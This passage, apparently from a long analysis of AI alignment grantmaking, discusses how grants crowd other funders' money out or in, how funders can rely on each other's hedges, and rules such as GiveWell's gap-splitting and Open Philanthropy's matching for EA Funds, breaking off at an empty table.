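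Economists have long doubted that real donors offset gifts so completely. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, supposes that people also get a "warm glow" from their own giving. Someone else's gift doesn't give them that feeling, so they cut their own giving by less than the standard model predicts. Foundations have similar reasons to keep giving. A programme officer may have promised a grantee support, or want the foundation to have a visible part in a field it helped to build. These reasons lower *c*, but the theory doesn't specify by how much.

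### What happens when charities receive grants

Simple comparisons of grants and donations can be very misleading. After a hurricane, for example, governments and private donors both give more to relief charities, which makes it look as if the grants attracted the donations. *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?* (Andreoni and Payne, 2011) used tax returns from 8,062 American social service charities between 1985 and 2002. To isolate the effect of government grants, it used only the variation linked to the seniority of each state's members of Congress, which shouldn't affect donors directly.

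In the simple comparison, donations rose by about 3 cents for each dollar of grants, but in the corrected one they fell by 76 cents, with a 95% range of roughly 18 cents to $1.34. The result also depended on which charities were counted. Leaving out crime and legal charities reduced the fall to 55 cents, while adding environmental charities raised it to $1.26.

Most of the fall in donations happened because the charities cut their own fundraising. They cut it by 14 cents for each dollar of grants, and a dollar of fundraising normally brought in about $5.64 in donations, so the cut cost them about 80 cents, slightly more than the whole decline. A funder can try to reduce this kind of crowding out, for example by asking a grantee to keep applying elsewhere. Andreoni and Payne suggest that governments could require charities to match part of a grant with new private donations.

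Andreoni and Payne's later study, *Crowding Out* (2013), is closer to an alignment funder's situation because it separates foundations from individuals. It examined about 12,000 Canadian charities. An extra $1,000 of government money reduced gifts from foundations and other charities by $150 to $300. These gifts averaged only about $14,000 a year per charity, against $88,000 from governments. At those averages, a 10% rise in government funding would cut these gifts by 10% to 19%, a strong reaction from a small source of funding. Individuals would have given more if the charities had kept up their fundraising.

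Andreoni and Payne think that individuals see a government grant as a sign of quality, whereas foundations already know the charity well and conclude that it needs their money less. They add that the foundations had already set this money aside for charity, so it probably went to other charities. The second half of the formula is therefore rarely zero when a foundation withdraws.

Grants can also attract money. *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* (Andreoni 2019) describes a study of more than 5,000 applications for British lottery grants of over £60,000. After scoring the applicants, a panel met to choose the winners and sometimes passed over a charity for one with a slightly lower score, which let the researchers compare similar charities that did and didn't get a grant. The grants raised the winners' total income and seemed to bring in other money, most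 clearly for charities with incomes under £1 million. The effect lasted well beyond the year of the award.

*Government support and charitable donations* (De Wit and Bekkers, 2017) combined the results of earlier studies. About two thirds of the estimates showed crowding out and one third crowding in. On average, an extra dollar of government support reduced donations by 64 cents in laboratory experiments and increased them by 6 cents in studies of real giving.

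### Public and private money for research

Research grants attract other money more often than charity grants do. *Federal Life Sciences Funding and University R&D* (Blume-Kohout, Kumar and Sood, 2009) studied 272 American universities from 1998 to 2006. The US National Institutes of Health has separate institutes for different diseases and subjects, and Congress changes their budgets from year to year. The study used those changes to predict each university's federal funding from the mix of institutes that had supported it before. An extra federal dollar brought in 33 cents from other sources, which makes *c* about −0.33. The effect was larger at lower-ranked universities, where outsiders learned more from a proposal having passed federal review.

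Lanahan, Graddy-Reed and Feldman, in *The Domino Effects of Federal Research Funding*, studied funding for individual fields within universities from 2010 to 2014. When federal funding rose by 1%, funding from industry rose by 0.47%, from non-profits by 0.41% and from state and local government by 0.22%. Because the federal government provided 63% of the funding and each of the others only 5% or 6%, these three increases together came to about 10 cents for each additional federal dollar. Lanahan and colleagues don't claim that the federal money caused the increases.

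Private funders step in when public money disappears. Babina, He and colleagues, in *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, followed researchers at 22 universities whose narrow fields lost at least 40% of their federal funding. Private funding rose by 29% in fields that had any, but researchers' total funding still fell by 14%. They were roughly twice as likely to patent something and published about 15% less, and the publications they lost tended to be the more basic and more cited ones. The new money was paying for different work, and the same could happen in alignment research. If a company replaces a foundation's support for an interpretability team, the budget may recover while the team moves to questions that matter more to the company.

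Governments also react to what companies fund. When the US defence research agency DARPA cut its funding for university computer science from $214 million to $123 million in 2004, one reason given was that companies were paying for more of it.

A funder's size limits how much of another funder's cuts it can replace. Physics Today's *Philanthropies selectively mitigate damage from lost federal science funding* reports that some foundations extended their grants for postdocs and graduate students after recent federal cuts. But in 2023 foundations and other non-profits directly provided only about 15% of the nearly $115 billion that American universities and research institutions spent on research.

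### How far the estimates carry over to alignment

Some of the disagreement comes from method, since estimates from one set of tax returns changed from +3 to −76 cents when the method changed. The studies also observe different people. De Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking, in *Crowding-out or crowding-in*, note that participants in experiments know exactly what the "government" has given and share the public good with only a few other donors. Both conditions strengthen crowding out. Ordinary donors are among thousands and usually have little idea how much public money a charity receives. De Wit and colleagues doubt that a single general figure would be useful, and they found little research on how foundations, companies and governments react to each other.

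Alignment funding is more like the laboratory in this respect, because a few funders, above all Coefficient Giving, provide most of the money, know the main organisations and often hear about each other's grants. Reinstein's notebook *Are charities in competition?* also finds more signs of substitution among large givers, and describes an experiment in which donors shifted money mainly between similar charities. So Coefficient's reaction to a grant for a group it already supports is probably closer to the laboratory's 0.64 than to the average for ordinary donors.

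However, Coefficient is short of grantmakers, so the dollars it saves when another funder covers a renewal may sit unspent for some time. The second half of the formula would then refer to spending that is a year or more away. The saved staff time could be worth more than the saved dollars, because Coefficient might use it to start something that no small funder could.

None of these studies measures reactions among alignment funders, so any value of *c* for the field is an extrapolation. The following starting values are judgements based on the evidence above.

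| Situation | Starting value of *c* | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A large, well-informed funder already supports the group | 0.6 | Experiments with few donors and full information |
| Several foundations each give the group a little | 0.2 | Canadian foundations' reaction to government grants |
| Nobody else supports the group, or their rules forbid it | 0 | Others have nothing to withdraw |
| The group is little known and the funder is a respected judge | −0.3 | Federal grants to American universities |

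### Endorsements, hiring and matched money

Three reactions are worth considering separately in alignment. The first is that other funders may treat a grant as an endorsement. A small donor who can't assess an agent foundations proposal may reasonably give because Coefficient approved it. Evidence from universities and small charities suggests that endorsements help most when the group receiving the grant has no reputation. A grant will attract little further money if other donors don't regard the funder as a careful judge.

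Endorsements matter most when a project can't start without a minimum sum. Suppose a new laboratory needs $5 million to open and no donor will provide more than $2 million. If each donor expects the others not to give, nobody gives. Andreoni describes a fundraisers' rule of thumb for securing about 30% of the target from a few large donors before announcing the campaign. The first $1.5 million could bring in the other $3.5 million, so *c* could be as low as −2.3. The same $1.5 million given after the laboratory had reached its target might attract no further donations.

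Even if no other funder changes its spending, a grant can add fewer researchers than expected because some of the money goes to higher pay. Babina and colleagues mention a long-standing worry that public research money has less effect when the supply of researchers barely responds to it. Suppose a 1% rise in pay attracts *e*% more people to a framing. A 10% rise in spending then increases the number of researchers by roughly 10 × *e*/(1 + *e*)%, and the rest goes to higher pay. The increase is about 5% if *e* is 1, but only 2% if *e* is 0.25.

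New staff may also come from another framing. If an agent foundations group hires an interpretability researcher whose old employer can't find a replacement, the net gain in the worked example is 0.0125 minus 0.00625 for the lost interpretability work. The old employer keeps the money for the salary but may not be able to spend it well for some time.

AI companies complicate this further because they can hire people whose training a foundation paid for. Suppose half of a newly funded agent foundations team leaves to do interpretability at a company and is not replaced, and that company work is worth half as much as the same work outside. A dollar spent on the team is then worth 0.5 × 0.0125 for the people who stay plus 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.00625 for those who leave, or about 0.0078. The funder could reduce the loss by guaranteeing salaries for several years, or by choosing people who have already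 turned down company jobs. If people are still likely to leave, it should count the grant partly as training for the companies.

Government programmes can attract money from companies. OpenAI's contribution to Britain's Alignment Project, for example, is about 26 pence for each pound from everyone else. If OpenAI would otherwise have spent nothing on outside alignment research, the programme's *c* for that contribution is about −0.26. If OpenAI would have given the same amount through its own grants, the programme changed who chose the recipients but attracted no new money. This is a serious possibility, because OpenAI had already announced grants for outside researchers in 2023. DARPA's cut is a warning of what could happen later if a government treats company contributions as a reason to reduce its own.

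### Estimating the reaction to a particular grant

A funder usually needs to know only whether *c* is above or below some threshold. In the worked example, a dollar is worth 0.04 in agent foundations, 0.02 in scalable oversight and 0.00625 in interpretability before the funder gives anything. If displaced money goes to interpretability and grants to scalable oversight cause no reaction, the first dollar should go to agent foundations unless *c* is above (0.04 − 0.02)/(0.04 − 0.00625), or about 0.59. Knowing that *c* is between 0 and 0.5 is therefore enough to make this decision.

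The most direct method is to ask the other funder what it would give the group if the grant went ahead and if it didn't. If a foundation would give $3 million without the grant and $2.2 million after a $2 million grant, *c* is 0.8/2, or 0.4. The foundation should also say what it would do with the $800,000, and when. GiveWell in effect chose a *c* of 0.5 when it dealt with the donor who disclosed a $1 million gift to SCI. A funder may slant its answer to get someone else to pay, which is one reason to agree on rules beforehand.

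The grantee can also tell the funder which applications are pending, whether it would withdraw any of them, and whether it had planned to approach new donors. If it intends to stop fundraising once the grant arrives, the funder can give less or make part of the grant conditional on continued fundraising.

A funder can check these answers against past grants. For every group it has supported alongside others, it can record what the others gave in the year before its grant and in the two years after. It needs several years of records because some funders react by changing only the timing of their payments. MinistryWatch reports that the Hewlett Foundation made an extra $50 million in cash available in 2025 without raising its total grants, so anyone who looked at that year alone could have mistaken the early payments for new money.

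Such records still have the hurricane problem, because a group that is doing well attracts many funders at once. A funder that scores its applicants can reduce this problem by comparing groups just above its cut-off with groups just below, as the lottery study did. The Alignment Project would be a good place to try this, since it turned down most of its applicants and must have had many near misses. The estimate would be rough, because even with 8,062 charities, Andreoni and Payne's estimate was uncertain by more than 50 cents in either direction. A funder with thirty near misses can hope to learn at most whether its grants tend to increase or decrease what others give.

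## Relying on other funders' hedges

Donors use "free riding" to describe two different problems. In the first, funders want the same combined portfolio, but each expects another to pay for the hedge. In the second, they want different portfolios, and each neglects work they all value to fund its own favourite. Comparing plans is enough to solve the first problem but not the second.

### Funders who agree but don't compare plans

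Suppose two foundations have $10 million each. Both think $14 million of the combined money should go to scalable oversight and $6 million to agent foundations, as a hedge. Each expects the other to give $4 million to scalable oversight and pay for the whole hedge, so each puts its own $10 million into scalable oversight. Scalable oversight gets $20 million and agent foundations gets nothing. If either foundation had been right about the other, the totals would have been what both wanted.

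The two funders could also give the hedge too much. If each expects the other to ignore it, each gives it $6 million, and it gets $12 million in total. The next table shows how much of the achievable good each combination produces. It uses Karnofsky's guess about returns because, with logarithmic returns, leaving a framing unfunded would count as an infinite loss.

| One foundation's grant to the hedge | Other gives $0 | Other gives $3 million | Other gives $6 million |
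|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 78% | 99% | 100% |
| $3 million | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| $6 million | 100% | 99% | 96% |

Leaving out the hedge does serious damage only if both foundations do it. A foundation that can't find out the other's plans should therefore give the hedge $3 million, half of what it wants the hedge to have. It then loses less than 2% in every column.

*Doing good together* (Todd, 2018) describes a similar pair of mistakes, using the example of a $100,000 funding gap at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group that has since closed. One donor assumes the gap will stay open without their gift, although others would probably fill it in time. Another is sure that others will fill it and concludes that giving would achieve nothing, although a gift would save the institute time and free those others to fund something else.

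The two foundations can solve the problem with one message. Once either says that it is giving everything to scalable oversight, the other's best response is to give $4 million there and $6 million to agent foundations. Neither has a reason to mislead the other, since they want the same totals. Coordination gets harder with more funders and more framings. Effective Altruism Concepts, a website that explains the movement's ideas, warns that the necessary communication and trust can take a lot of effort to maintain.

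### Funders who disagree

Now suppose the two foundations have $1 million each and disagree. One prefers interpretability and thinks agent foundations is worthless, while the other thinks the reverse. Each values $1,000 of scalable oversight at one point and $1,000 of its favourite at 1.5 points. The table shows one foundation's points for each combination of choices.

| | Other funds scalable oversight | Other funds its own favourite |
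|---|---|---|
| It funds scalable oversight | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| It funds its own favourite | 2,500 | 1,500 |

Each foundation gets 500 more points by funding its favourite, whatever the other does. So both fund their favourites, scalable oversight gets nothing, and each foundation ends with 1,500 points. If both had funded scalable oversight, each would have had 2,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and learning the other's plan doesn't help, because the favourite is the better choice in both columns.

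A third foundation with a different favourite makes joining more attractive. Each foundation still gets 1,500 points by acting alone, but gets 3,000 if all three fund scalable oversight together. In general, suppose *n* foundations have equal budgets, and each rates its favourite *k* times as high as the shared choice and the others' favourites at zero. They do better by putting everything into the shared choice than by acting alone only if *n* is greater than *k*. For example, two foundations that each rate their favourite ten times as high as the shared choice would each get 2,000 points by joining and 10,000 by acting alone.

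Alignment funders would probably gain less from joining than these examples suggest, because they want much the same outcome and seldom think each other's favourites worthless. If each of the two original foundations valued every $1,000 spent on the other's favourite at half a point, acting alone would bring 1,500 + 500 = 2,000 points, the same as joining.

Diminishing returns also reduce the problem. Suppose each of the two foundations has $10 million, puts a weight of 0.6 on its favourite and 0.4 on scalable oversight, and faces logarithmic returns. Acting alone, each gives $7.5 million to its favourite and $2.5 million to scalable oversight, for a total of $5 million to scalable oversight. The best compromise gives scalable oversight $8 million and each favourite $6 million. The compromise is worth as much to each foundation as a 5.6% increase in both budgets.

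With three such foundations, the compromise is worth about 14%. With two that rate their favourites ten times as high as scalable oversight, it is worth less than 2%, or about $330,000. So funders can nearly always gain from cooperating, but strong disagreement makes the gain small. A long negotiation could cost $330,000 in staff time.

Strong disagreement also gives funders a reason to spend money on persuading each other's donors. Suppose two foundations have $1 million each, and each counts ten points for every $1,000 spent on its own favourites and none for other spending. Each could spend $200,000 on a campaign that moves $300,000 of the other's money to its own favourites. If only one does this, it ends with 11,000 points and the other with 7,000. If both do, the campaigns cancel out and each ends with 8,000 points, compared with 10,000 if neither had campaigned.

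If funders act alone, work that everyone values a little, such as conferences, shared software and training programmes, should be short of money. Alignment doesn't fit this well, because fieldbuilding received far more than any research direction in the dataset of 79 grants. A likely reason is that one funder provides most of the philanthropic money. It can't expect anyone else to pay for shared goods on that scale, so it gains little by waiting.

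### Whether filling gaps is fair

A funder that leaves its favourite cause to others and fills the gaps is also relying on them. *Fund Causes Open Phil Underfunds (Instead of Your Most Preferred Causes)* gives the example of Alice, who bought bonds because her colleagues bought stocks. A commenter found this approach uncooperative and possibly destructive. The objection also applies to framings. For example, suppose there are 100 funders with equal budgets, where half want to spend everything on interpretability and half want an even split between interpretability and agent foundations.

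Suppose half of the funders, with half of the money, want an even split between interpretability and agent foundations, and the other half want to fund only interpretability. If all of them follow their own opinions, interpretability gets 75% of the money and agent foundations gets 25%. But if the funders who want an even split fill gaps instead, they put all their money into agent foundations, and each area gets 50%. They then get the portfolio they wanted, and the other half's opinion has no influence.

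The commenter thought a 75 to 25 split was essentially right if the two groups were equally likely to be correct. With logarithmic returns, that split is exactly right, because the two groups' weights average to 0.75 and 0.25.

Gap-filling also rewards secrecy. If interpretability's supporters could convince the others that they were splitting their own money evenly, the others would split theirs evenly too, and the totals would return to 75 and 25. Simnegar, who wrote the original post, agreed that a donor who cared only about winning would reveal nothing and give last, and called these "awful norms". But Simnegar added that a donor who refuses to fill gaps while everyone else does may end up with less than a fair share of influence.

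The same problem arises in the worked example with $120 million, where the funder has a sixth of the money. The others put 80% of theirs into interpretability, while the funder's ideal is 50%. The funder gives nothing to interpretability and gives $9 million and $11 million to the other two areas. This reduces interpretability's share of the total to 67%, which is 44% of the way from 80% to the funder's ideal.

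How far the funder should hold back depends on whose opinions the other $100 million represents. If the money reflects what its owners believe, and many of them formed their opinions independently, it is reasonable to count every dollar equally, which gives average weights of 0.75, 0.175 and 0.075. The best grants are then 10, 6 and 4, the same as if the funder had ignored everyone else. By its own estimate, the funder loses a quarter of the good it could do by making these grants.

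If one adviser chose where nearly all of the $100 million went, the funder faces only one opposing opinion. If it gives that opinion as much weight as its own, it makes grants of 0, 10.7 and 9.3, which by the funder's own estimate do almost as much good as 0, 9 and 11. Alignment is closer to this case, since one organisation directs more than half of the field's philanthropic money. So a funder can give weight to the majority's opinion and still fill most of the same gaps.

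Both calculations measure gaps against an ideal allocation that takes other funders' opinions into account, so filling those gaps is a form of cooperation. But a funder that works out this shared ideal alone risks arriving at something close to the allocation it already preferred.

Some funding gaps don't reflect anyone's judgement of the work. The same commenter had no objection to filling the gaps that Good Ventures left in 2024, because Good Ventures had left them to limit the disputes it took on. Filling a gap is just as fair when the law forbids a grant or nobody had time to assess it. A different commenter noted that Open Philanthropy itself chose causes that others neglected. On that view, it would have little reason to object if smaller donors funded what it neglected.

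### When another funder's hedge is safe to rely on

A funder may abandon even a hedge it has announced. Suppose one of the two foundations that want a 14 to 6 split promises the whole $6 million for agent foundations. It may move that money to scalable oversight after the other foundation has committed its budget. The next table shows how much the other foundation should give to agent foundations as insurance, again using Karnofsky's guess about returns.

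| Chance that the promised hedge survives | Other foundation's grant to the hedge |
|---|---|
| 100% | $0 |
| 90% | $1.4 million |
| 75% | $2.4 million |
| 50% | $3.7 million |
| 0% | $6 million |

Even if the promised money is 90% likely to arrive, the other foundation should provide $1.4 million, because the first dollars matter most if that money doesn't come. It should rely completely on the hedge only if it is nearly certain that the money will come, or if it would have time to replace it.

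Relying on another funder's hedge requires four things. First, the hedge has to be visible, so that nobody has to guess. A published grant with a recipient, an amount and an end date is visible, but a statement that an organisation cares about a framing is not.

The hedge also has to be durable, and how long it must last depends on how long others would need to replace it. If hiring a new agent foundations team takes two years and the hedge can end with six months' notice, the framing could go without a team for 18 months. Coefficient Giving's two-year commitment to Redwood Research is fairly durable at the start, but becomes less durable as its end approaches without a renewal.

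The hedge has to be large enough by the relying funder's own calculation. If that funder wants agent foundations to have $6 million and the hedge provides $4 million, a $2 million gap remains, even if the hedge's owner thinks $4 million is enough. Some of the hedge's spending may also not count, as when a company keeps its results private.

Finally, the owner has to know that others depend on the hedge. Otherwise it will consider only its own loss when deciding whether to leave, and it may even be relying on them to take over. Open Philanthropy admitted that it should have better anticipated Good Ventures' withdrawal. If the adviser that recommended the grants didn't foresee this, an outside funder relying on those grants was unlikely to. Telling the owner doesn't oblige it to stay, but it lets the owner warn the others before leaving.

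Hedges that look safe can fail at the same time. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person Chen consulted relayed an estimate of 10% from the AI model Claude, but would have guessed higher. Such a fall would hurt Moskovitz and the new Anthropic donors at the same time, and Chen suspects that Tallinn is heavily exposed to AI too.

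If two funders each have a 10% chance of abandoning a framing for unrelated reasons, there is a 1% chance that both will. If a fall in AI shares would drive out both, the chance is close to 10%. Another of Chen's contacts wondered whether losing both would matter, because safety funding might be much less valuable if AI slowed down. That may be true of urgent work on current models, but agent foundations mainly needs more time. A slowdown would provide it, so the framing could lose its funding just as it became more promising.

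### Hedges inside AI companies

When outsiders rely on a company's research, the company can change its priorities, as happened with reverse-engineering neural networks. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues, announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to solving nearer-term safety problems and measuring progress on concrete tasks. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic. That team had aimed to understand networks' mechanisms fully, and now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

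A funder that had left reverse engineering to these two companies would have lost much of its hedge within about a year. It might also have found out late, because both teams were describing a change from the previous year. Their reasons weren't independent either, since both wanted to study the worrying behaviour of newer models. Lindsey adds that these models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes tools that look inside them more urgent. Such developments affect every leading company at about the same time.

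The DeepMind team also gave a reason that bears on the value of the work. It was disappointed with the progress of ambitious reverse engineering, both its own and other people's. The team described the work as one bet among several, and didn't call it useless or say it should stop. But it encouraged more researchers, in universities as well as companies, to follow its new approach.

An outside funder should therefore reconsider both its weights and how much others spend. In the worked example, suppose $50 million of the $80 million for interpretability came from companies doing reverse engineering, and they moved all of it to other work. If the funder kept its original weight of 0.5 on interpretability, it should now give interpretability $5 million instead of nothing. But if the companies' disappointment lowers that weight even modestly, to below about 0.43, the funder should again give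 nothing.

Outsiders still can't see clearly how AI companies hedge. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs". It proposes publishing, among other things, how companies divide their computing power. These figures would help a funder judge a company's hedge only if they were broken down by safety agenda. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to what its internal risk assessment teams have.

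*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. It redacted nothing, but a funder can't assume that a company will always let outsiders publish bad news about its safety work.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, an archive of safety goals that the company has completed or substantially changed, provides some evidence on durability. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system for finding ways around its safeguards that would do at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty programme combined. It finished in October 2026, ahead of its January 2027 deadline. So the company can keep a specific promise, and the archive makes changes easier to trace. But the archive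 records goals after they have changed, which is too late for a funder that needed a year's warning.

Company hedges are often large enough to rely on, but it is harder to meet the condition that the company knows who depends on its hedge and takes this into account. Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes a team that trains and tests the company's own models, and an outside foundation's portfolio probably has little influence on what such a team does next. Work that improves products is more likely to last, although OpenAI's Superalignment team existed for only ten months.

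There seems to be, as a reasonable guess, a 50% to 75% chance that a company will continue its work for two or three years on a framing that doesn't help its products. Based on the table above, the funder would then pay for about half of the hedge. The money could keep together an outside team able to grow if the company leaves. For reverse engineering, suitable people already exist. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* names David Bau and Yonatan Belinkov, both at universities, among those pursuing it.

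## Agreements between funders that decide separately

Funders can agree on how to share costs and still choose their grants separately. In 2014 Holden Karnofsky, writing for GiveWell, described the "giver's dilemma" that such agreements have to solve. Two donors are each willing and able to fill a charity's whole funding gap. If one learns that the other will pay, the first does better by giving elsewhere, so each has a reason to hide its plans and wait.

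Suppose an interpretability group needs $2 million and two foundations have $2 million each. Each foundation values the group at 10 points, its own second choice at 7 and the other foundation's second choice at 2.

| What happens | Points for one foundation |
|---|---|
| The other pays for the group, and it funds its own second choice | 17 |
| They pay half each and spend the rest on their second choices | 14.5 |
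| It pays for the group, and the other funds its own second choice | 12 |
| Both wait too long and end up funding their second choices | 9 |

If one foundation knew the other would never pay, it should fund the group itself, because 12 is better than 9. But each may wait for the other to pay, hoping to get 17, and then both get 9. An agreement to pay half each removes the reason to wait.

### Splitting the difference over SCI

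GiveWell faced the dilemma with the donor who planned to give SCI $1 million. Its compromise target of $6.8 million was halfway between what SCI would have received if GiveWell had fully taken that plan into account and what it would have received if the donor hadn't disclosed the plan. The donor's limit of $8.3 million wasn't used in this calculation, so the donor couldn't have raised the target by exaggerating it.

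David Barry, a reader of the blog, suggested weighting each side's target by the money it would contribute. GiveWell expected to direct $3.3 million to SCI and the donor would give $1 million, so the weighted average of GiveWell's $6.3 million target and the donor's $8.3 million target was $6.77 million. But if the donor had named a target of $25 million, the $1 million gift would have raised the combined target by $4.35 million. Barry therefore preferred to use $7.3 million as the donor's figure, since that was the most the donor could achieve alone, and to recalculate the weights as GiveWell's contribution changed.

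| Method | SCI's total | What the donor's $1 million adds |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell makes full use of the information | $6.3 million | $0 |
| Barry's preferred average | $6.52 million | $220,000 |
| Barry's first average | $6.77 million | $470,000 |
| GiveWell's midpoint | $6.8 million | $500,000 |
| The donor stays silent and gives last | $7.3 million | $1 million |

Under every compromise in the table, the donor would still have done better by staying silent. The midpoint only halves the penalty for honesty. A donor has reason to accept that penalty if the two sides will deal with each other for years, as the main alignment funders will but someone making a single large gift will not.

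Another reader, Michelle Hutchinson, doubted that donors with similar values needed to split the gap. One donor could fill it while both decided together where the other's money should go. They would make fewer grants, and sharing information should improve that decision. This suits alignment foundations that are short of staff, provided they trust each other's judgement.

### Rules for sharing a gap

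A foundation can't bargain with thousands of small donors, so it needs a rule that works without discussion. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) compares three such rules: waiting and filling whatever gap remains, matching other people's gifts, and splitting the gap. GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali, May 9, 2016* (2016), which records an economist's advice, adds a mixed rule, in which the funder pays a fixed share, waits, and then covers part of the remaining gap. The table applies all four rules to a $10 million gap.

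| What the large funder does | Total if others give $0 | Total if others give $2 million | Total if others give $5 million | What another dollar from others adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fills whatever remains | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million | Nothing |
| Matches gifts one for one | $0 | $4 million | $10 million | $2 |
| Pays half | $5 million | $7 million | $10 million | $1 |
| Pays half, then half of what is missing | $7.5 million | $8.5 million | $10 million | 50 cents |
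| Pays half, then tops up to 80% | $8 million | $8 million | $10 million | Nothing until others have given $3 million, then $1 |

If a large funder fills whatever gap other donors leave, each grantee gets exactly the total the large funder wants, but the other donors' choices no longer affect that total. GiveWell expected individuals to give its top charities tens of millions of dollars in 2015 and feared losing much of that if Good Ventures promised to cover everything.

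Matching gives others the strongest reason to donate, but it also lets them decide how the large funder's money is divided. A charity that small donors overlook gets nothing from the large funder either. Ali added that economists hadn't settled whether people who expect a match give half as much as they otherwise would.

With splitting, the large funder moves first, and everyone else then knows how much is left to raise. Small donors' gifts count in full. At least half of every funding gap gets filled, but some of it may stay open. Ali had not heard of splitting before but thought it defensible. The mixed rules reduce the risk of an unfilled gap by making small gifts count for less. Topping up to 80% is awkward for small donors because their gifts add nothing unless others give enough to pass the threshold.

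Ali also described the *1/n rule*, under which each of *n* funders pays an equal share of the cost. If everyone follows the rule, the shares add up to the right total without the funders having to communicate. If one of five funders doesn't, a fifth of the money is missing. The rule also assumes that the funders agree on the size of the gap. When they don't, each can pay its share of the total it wants. Oliver Habryka has used this version when recommending grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If one funder wants a group to have $6 million and another wants $10 million, they pay $3 million and $5 million, and the group gets $8 million. Neither funder can raise the other's payment by exaggerating, because each pays half of the total it names itself.

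Funders in Lightcone Commons divide the cost of a project they all want in proportion to how much each is giving away. Equal shares would be unreasonable when one funder's budget is fifty times another's.

### Good Ventures' rule for 2015

GiveWell chose splitting for 2015, with an exception for the most important gaps. It recommended that Good Ventures give the greater of two amounts:

- 100% of the gaps GiveWell thought somebody had to fill, which came to $24.9 million.
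- 50% of a wider set of gaps that seemed clearly better than giving cash to very poor people and would also suit individual donors. This came to about $44.4 million, so the full set was about $88.8 million.

Good Ventures was to fill the gaps in order of priority until it had spent the $44.4 million. The first $24.9 million covered all the must-fund gaps, and the other $19.5 million went to the next gaps on the list. Individuals could give to the remaining gaps. If the must-fund gaps had totaled $60 million, Good Ventures would have paid all $60 million, about two thirds of the wider set, because GiveWell cared more about filling those gaps than about other donors' incentives.

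GiveWell chose 50% largely because it did not depend on a forecast. If GiveWell had predicted that individuals would give $30 million and had asked Good Ventures for the other $58.8 million, Good Ventures would have been filling the remaining gap in advance, and donors who noticed would have had the same reason to stop giving. To avoid this, GiveWell also announced Good Ventures' grants before December, when most individuals give. In 2014 it had also decided not to publish running totals, except to warn donors when a charity was sure to reach its maximum.

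### Objections, and why the rule lasted one year

Carl Shulman pointed out on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium that when a funder splits funding gaps with other donors each year, and unfilled gaps carry over, the funder ends up offsetting the other donors' gifts. If the funder pays half of the open gap each year and all of the unfilled part carries over to the next, an extra $1 million from a small donor in the first year reduces the funder's payments by $500,000 in the second year, $250,000 in the third, and eventually nearly $1 million in total. The gift then mostly makes the funding arrive sooner. If only half of an unfilled gap survives to the next year, the reductions add up to about a third of the gift.

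How much this matters in alignment depends on what the money is for. A laboratory that couldn't afford a computing cluster this year will probably still want one next year. A shortfall in salary funding is less likely to carry over, because the researchers will have taken other jobs. A large funder can avoid the problem by committing at the start to dollar amounts for several years.

In *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, Hoffman objected to the idea of a fair share. Small donors had shown no sign of withdrawing, so Hoffman saw no reason to guard against that. If shares reflected wealth, Good Ventures should probably pay more than 80%, which would have been at least $71 million. Hoffman also thought partial funding misled people by suggesting both that Good Ventures considered these charities among the best uses of its money and that there wasn't enough money to fund them fully.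 Yet the foundation planned to give away about $10 billion.

Karnofsky replied that splitting was meant to approximate what a friendly discussion with the other donors would have produced. GiveWell expected individuals to give more over time, and a share based on their current giving would have discouraged that growth. GiveWell had also explained openly why it was leaving gaps. The growth argument is good and also applies to alignment, where several funders are expanding quickly. But Hoffman was right that donors can misread a gap. A foundation that deliberately leaves half of a grantee's budget unfunded should say so, because a small donor may otherwise take the gap for a partial rejection.

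The rule ended for a different reason. Karnofsky (2016), in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, reported a tentative guess that money saved for later would do more good than gifts to GiveWell's top charities. As a rough illustration, Karnofsky imagined four ways in which Good Ventures might find something five times as good as those charities, each with an independent 10% chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Even if a saved dollar does no good when all four fail, it is worth on average at least 0.34 × 5 = 1.7 times as much as a dollar given now.

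On its own, this was a reason to give the top charities as little as possible. But Karnofsky's opinion was unstable, and following every change in it could have moved more than $100 million a year, which would have made it very hard for the charities to plan. Karnofsky was also uneasy about cutting deeply into widely accepted kinds of giving because of speculative estimates. The recommendation was $50 million, similar to the year before, and it no longer depended on the size of the gaps.

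The change is therefore weak evidence about whether splitting works. Karnofsky still favoured splitting as the default for the hardest coordination problems, but regretted spending so much of 2016 on coordination when the value of saved money was the more important question. An alignment funder should work out what its money could do elsewhere before calculating its fair share.

### Matching in AI safety

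In 2023 Open Philanthropy used matching to make another funder, EA Funds, less dependent on it. EA Funds ran the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports the effective altruism movement's groups and projects. Open Philanthropy had been covering all of EA Funds' operating costs and much of both funds' grantmaking, and the chairs of both funds also worked at Open Philanthropy. In August, EA Funds announced that the chairs would step down and that a match would replace Open Philanthropy's fixed grant. For six months, Open Philanthropy would add $2 to every $1 donated, up to $3.5 million for each fund. It would not match funders who gave the two funds more than $5 million a year, or who seemed to give more than $20 million a year to related work.

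Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy explained that the match was meant to amplify the judgement of outsiders who had evaluated the funds and liked them. Open Philanthropy would probably have spent any unclaimed money on its own grants for similar purposes. Donations to the funds therefore changed where Open Philanthropy's money went, unlike donations under a match that the funder intends to pay in full anyway.

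| | Long-Term Future Fund | EA Infrastructure Fund |
|---|---|---|
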